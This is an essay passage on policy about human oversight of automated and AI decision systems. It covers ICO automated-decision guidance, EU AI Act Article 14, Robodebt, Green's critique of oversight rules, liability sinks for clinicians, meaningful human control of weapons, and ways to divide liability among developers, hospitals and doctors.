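The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, sets out what makes human involvement meaningful in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Under the guidance, the reviewer should have the training to understand the system's limits and the authority to alter the decision, and should consider the data behind it. The reviewer must act before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the software or entering the data doesn't count. Occasional spot checks are also insufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked, so the random audits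 recommended earlier don't turn an automated decision into a human one.

A caseworker could satisfy every item on the draft's list and still miss the error in a Robodebt debt. If she had considered the data and factors behind the debt, she would have found that the annual tax figure matched the averaged income, but the data did not include the person's actual income in each fortnight.

The guidance covers simple software as well as AI, but it distinguishes evaluating personal information from merely applying a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Income averaging is used to infer what someone earned, so it would be a poor argument to say that it only applies such a rule. An agency might still make that argument, so clearer wording in the final version would help.

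The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance would follow in the summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still calls its guidance on the subject "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to consider, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

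Whereas the GDPR concerns individual decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include assessing whether someone qualifies for public benefits, and reducing or reclaiming those benefits.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could do great harm. The rule doesn't cover benefit decisions, so Article 14 does not require a second person to agree before an agency stops a family's payments.

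These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of the AI amendments to 29 June 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits, and the second is for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

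Article 14 of the EU AI Act would probably not apply to a new scheme like Robodebt, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as income averaging. Data-protection law is the better safeguard against simple automation. Neither law guarantees that human reviewers will do their job well, and Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that requiring human review can lend legitimacy to a flawed tool.

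### What a caseworker needs

The caseworker first needs information that does not come from the software. This means payslips or a call to the employer in a debt case, and the original report and the family's full records in a child-protection case. The agency should collect the evidence itself where it has the power, since it can contact an employer more easily than a claimant who left the job five years ago can. The caseworker should also hear from the person before deciding, because a claimant can often explain a mismatch in one sentence.

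The reviewer also needs the power to pause the action, and pausing should take no more effort than approving. In benefit cases, payments should continue until she has finished, and an unanswered letter should lead to a phone call or a visit instead of a finding of fraud. In child protection, waiting may be dangerous, so she needs the power to send an investigator immediately despite a low score, as the Allegheny workers could.

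A caseworker should be able to pause more than one case, because a single fault can affect thousands of people. If she discovers that a debt was calculated from averaged income, every other debt calculated the same way may have the same fault. The agency could let her put the letters for all of those debts on hold for a few days while a specialist looks at the method. It could also send letters in small batches at first, and release each new batch only after staff have checked a sample of the previous one.

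Finally, the reviewer's caseload has to leave her time to use the information and the power. If a proper check of a fraud flag takes two hours, Michigan's 53,633 flags would have needed about 107,000 hours over roughly 20 months. At 130 hours of casework a month each, that would have taken about 41 full-time staff. With ten people, the agency could have checked about a quarter of the flags. In that case, it should have raised fewer flags or left the unchecked ones pending with payments unchanged.

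Robodebt's debts averaged about $4,300, far more than the wages for a two-hour check, so the department could have afforded to investigate them if they had been real. A proposed saving was probably never real if it disappears when someone checks the cases.

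## Whether to require a person, and who is responsible when review fails

Rules that require a person to approve serious actions rest on a simple argument:

1. Serious actions need a check on machine error.
2. People can provide that check.
3. Someone must be answerable for each serious action.
4. Therefore, a person must approve each one.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, even if all three premises are true. A fixed limit on the dose an infusion pump can deliver also checks the machine, and a hospital's medical director can answer for a system without approving each of its outputs. Supporters of the rule also have to show that case-by-case approval is a better check than the alternatives and a fair way to make someone answerable.

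### Whether a check does more good than harm

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors dispute the need for physicians to check AI in some kinds of medicine. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), they claim that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so physicians who try to correct it will probably make the results worse.

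This is plausible, because a reviewer of accurate software can easily block more correct answers than wrong ones, as the example of 1,000 proposals showed. In the 106 experiments described earlier, combining people with AI also tended to worsen performance when the AI was better than the people at the task.

However, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that studies in which AI alone beats doctors don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Ranji finds another reason for caution in medicine's decades of work on quality improvement. In the Kenyan study of AI Consult, for example, the records contained fewer errors, but patients did not report significantly better recovery. Vinod Khosla, one of Emanuel's co-authors, is a venture capitalist who invests in AI.

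Software with better average accuracy would still need a check, because one fault can harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, while a doctor's bad habit harms only her own patients. But the check doesn't have to be a person who reads every case.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The most detailed criticism concerns the premise that people can catch the machine's errors. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise an official's freedom to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

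Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these rules expect. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk approve every decision. Officials who have real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. The evidence about judges is less clear, because whether they detained too many people depends partly on how one weighs liberty against the risk of crime.

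The review task may also be unreasonable. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green argues that finding these mistakes is harder than making the predictions.

He also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But courts have no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and when it can change one, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the worry that the score is wrong or biased.

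Human review can work. Green acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the tool's errors, and the later Swedish mammography trial found more cancers with radiologists making every recall decision. In both cases, experienced staff could examine evidence other than the score. A supporter of required approval could accept most of Green's criticism and say that approval should count only where tests show that reviewers catch errors. That is close to Green's view, since he doesn't want to let algorithms decide alone.

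### Making the agency justify the system

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable no matter how accurate the software is, and he includes facial recognition by police among these. For the remaining uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision requires individual discretion.

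| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps | People decide alone |

Green would also require an agency that wants people and software to work together to show that the combination works. Researchers would test it on members of the public, then on the officials who will use it, and the agency would keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before launch. Green's model for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council decides whether departments may use a surveillance technology.

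This process would probably have stopped Robodebt. The department would have had to show that dividing annual income evenly across fortnights gives what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and it could not have done so.

A council can also approve a report as mechanically as a clerk approves a score. Armed forces can't publish a classified targeting system for public comment, although a legislative committee with security clearance could do a similar job. Approving the system in advance also does little for a claimant whose circumstances nobody foresaw, because she still needs someone who can look at her case.

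### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what went wrong. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations that built and chose it.

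Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to use the system. Green would still hold such officers accountable, but less so if the agency should never have used the algorithm or if nobody could reasonably have overseen it.

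In *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, Tom Lawton, Phillip Morgan and colleagues warn that the usual model of AI support can make a clinician a "liability sink", reduced to a "sense check" on the software but still legally accountable for the result.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Clinician in the loop*, an article in The BMJ. They say that keeping a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on this arrangement. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have unnecessary and harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable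 for the delay if the lump is cancer.

A calculation with invented figures shows how liability could distort her decision. Suppose she thinks the chance of cancer is 3%. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad for the patient as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile only above about 5%, so she should override the alarm. But if she expects a missed cancer to be 100 times as bad for her personally as a needless biopsy, accepting the alarm is safer for her above about 1%. The threat of blame is meant to make her careful, but here it gives her a reason to accept an alarm she should override.

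Some people who work on hospital AI share this concern. One legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared relying on physicians to catch errors to removing every football player except the goalkeeper.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control", but for years the phrase had no precise definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in 2018, with two conditions. *Tracking* requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

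Neither condition requires someone to approve each case. A person who presses a button without knowing anything about the target may satisfy neither, while an autonomous eye test might satisfy both if it reliably refers diseased patients and someone at the company or clinic understands its failures and is accountable for them.

Suppose the endocrinologist accepts the false alarm, and the patient has an operation she didn't need. The developer knew that the tool often mistook this type of cyst for cancer but did not warn the hospital, which never tested the tool on its own patients. Tracking fails because the visible signs of a harmless cyst, which were a good reason not to operate, did not affect the result. Tracing probably fails too, because it requires one person who both understands the tool's weakness and accepts responsibility. The doctor accepts responsibility without knowing about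 the weakness, and the developer, who understands it, accepts no responsibility for it.

The doctor is therefore partly in a moral crumple zone, but she had the scan and her own opinion, so she was not powerless. She would deserve much more blame if the developer had warned her about such cysts and she had approved the operation without looking again.

Suppose a commander approves a strike on a building that her target file describes as a barracks but that is now a clinic. An analyst had noticed the change, but the correction never reached the file, as reportedly happened with the school at Minab. Tracking fails again because the fact that should have prevented the strike could not affect it. The commander accepted responsibility when she took command, but tracing also requires her to have understood how staff and software compiled the target list and what they had left unchecked.

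A commander who didn't understand this has a weaker excuse than the doctor, who can't redesign the tool or rewrite the hospital's contract. The commander can often ask how old the records are, order another check or postpone the strike. The person most at risk of unfair blame may be a junior analyst who handled the file last and had two minutes to read it.

### In defence of the clinician

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary by two American physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, and their case for the doctor's role doesn't depend on doctors being more accurate. Choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and there may be no single correct answer. Someone has to answer for that choice, and they argue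 that a clinician who will be held to account weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

This argument is persuasive for a conversation about whether to have thyroid surgery. It is a much weaker reason for a radiologist to approve every scan that software has read, because whether a cancer is present does have a correct answer. Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it, so a doctor who accepts alarms to protect herself would not own her decisions.

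The American Medical Association (AMA) has defended the doctor's role more broadly. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. The AMA also opposes letting AI replace physicians when insurers decide what to cover. But its October 2026 framework for AI agents is more flexible. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", and says oversight can change as evidence accumulates.

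Patients seem to want a doctor involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist needed to oversee the AI. This preference is a good reason to offer patients a doctor's oversight, but it isn't evidence that the oversight catches errors.

### The same dispute over targeting

Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that human approval gives only an illusion of legitimacy if the person can't judge whether the target is lawful. For example, a civilian who joins the fighting loses legal protection only while taking part. An officer approving a civilian as a target needs to know what that civilian is doing at the time, and she may not be able to tell from a profile compiled from phone signals and satellite images. Anthropic's refusal to let its models control fully autonomous weapons, by contrast, suggests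 that human approval is the central safeguard.

Villar thinks people can exercise real judgment when software presents information, but that software deprives them of the context they need when it turns that information into targets ready for attack. She doesn't call for a ban on military AI.

Her distinction is useful, but the boundary is hard to draw. Human analysts also give commanders finished target files, and nobody thinks this always prevents judgment. Software that recommends a target could also add context by showing nearby schools and the age of each record. It matters more whether the commander has the time and access to examine the underlying evidence. By that standard, the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described would fail, but a careful review of a recommended target might pass.

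### Decisions owed to a person

Some people would require a human decision even if machines made fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, partly because they lack morality and mortality. On this view, killing even a lawful target treats him as an object if no person has considered whether he should die.

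The main reply is that victims of avoidable errors also have a claim. Suppose that, in 1,000 strikes, people would hit 30 wrong targets and a machine would hit 20. Requiring human judgment would then mean ten more attacks on people who should have been safe, and their families would take little comfort in knowing that a person made the mistake. Someone who lives near the fighting and doesn't know which building will be hit has good reason to prefer the machine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who can act out of fear or anger.

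Defenders of the human decision can answer that some duties are owed to each individual, even when ignoring them would lead to fewer mistakes overall. A defendant, for example, can demand a hearing even if a formula would convict fewer innocent people. Defenders can also argue that no one has shown that machines make fewer wrongful attacks in a real war. But if each target is owed a judgment, an officer who approves an attack after confirming only that the target is a man hasn't met that duty.

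In a planned strike, an armed force can often respect both claims by requiring a commander and a software check to agree, as in the earlier example of the surgeon. This takes more time and rejects more valid targets. The conflict is weaker when a battery fires at an incoming rocket, because the target isn't a person. It is hardest to resolve when soldiers are attacking too quickly for anyone to judge each shot.

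The argument extends less easily to public services. Parents who may lose custody of a child have a strong claim to be heard by someone who can respond to what they say, but a claimant whose payment stopped by mistake may care much more about getting it back quickly than about who restores it.

### Alternatives to approving every case

| Alternative | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
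| Autonomy within tested limits | Test the system, set its limits and take the cases outside them | Rare errors take many cases to find |
| Review of the system | Approve the method, audit the results and suspend it if necessary | A person with an unusual case may suffer before the next audit |
| Shared liability | Pay for harm according to how far they could have prevented it | It mostly helps after the harm, if victims can prove their case |

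Letting an AI system act alone within tested limits suits a narrow task with a measurable answer, such as the eye test. Payment rules and law can prevent this even when the evidence is good. The American medical reference service epocrates notes that reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician, and that regulation and liability are based on the assumption that a clinician is supervising. A hospital may therefore have a reason to keep requiring a doctor's signature even if it no longer improves care.

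Reviewing the system can reveal errors that can't be seen in any single case. Abulibdeh et al. argue that a lone reviewer easily misses harms to particular groups of patients, and that making individuals responsible hides the role of institutions. Suppose software misses 10% of cancers in one group and 5% in another. A doctor who sees 20 patients with cancer from each group would expect two misses in the first and one in the second, which is almost no evidence of a disparity. A hospital network with 2,000 such patients from each group would expect 200 and 100.

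Price (2026) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that giving the physician final responsibility poorly reflects modern medicine. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes his alternative of testing that systems work with minimal clinician oversight and then spot-checking them. This would relieve doctors of an unrealistic burden, but someone would need the staff and authority to do the spot checks.

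### Dividing the liability

Shared liability can support either alternative, or case-by-case approval. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The distinction matters because a court can order a hospital to pay without finding that the doctor behaved badly, and when a professional body disciplines a doctor, the software may remain unfixed.

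*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests a sensible division of duties. Developers define what a system is for, document its limits and test updates. Hospitals choose it, test it locally, train staff and respond to incidents. Clinicians interpret its output for the patient. In the thyroid example, the developer would be liable for concealing the known weakness, the hospital for failing to test the tool, and the doctor only for ignoring what she could reasonably have seen. To spare the patient from suing all three, the law could make the hospital pay the compensation first and then let it recover money from the others.

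The AMA supports a similar split, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the proposal also targets indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that move the cost of a claim from one party to another. Without limits on these clauses, a developer could accept legal responsibility but make the hospital pay.

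In November 2026 the AMA went further and adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for physicians who reject AI advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. That would help the endocrinologist who has good reason to think the lump is harmless. But blanket protection would also cover a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan. A better policy would protect doctors who can give a reason based on the case, whether they accept or reject the advice.

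The law in England and Wales leaves doctors more exposed. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, explains that courts have not treated software as a "product" under the Act. AI inside a smart fridge would be covered, but a standalone diagnostic tool probably wouldn't, so a patient would usually have to prove negligence. A court could divide the blame between a hospital that deployed the tool carelessly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy, but hardly any precedents show what it would expect of either.

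Liability is a much weaker safeguard in war. Civilians can rarely realistically sue a foreign armed force or its software supplier, and criminal law generally requires proof of what an individual knew or intended. If ten people each make a small mistake, a court may find nobody guilty even though the strike was wrong. An armed force therefore has more reason than a hospital to decide before an operation who must check the records, who can stop a strike, and which senior officer is responsible for the procedure.
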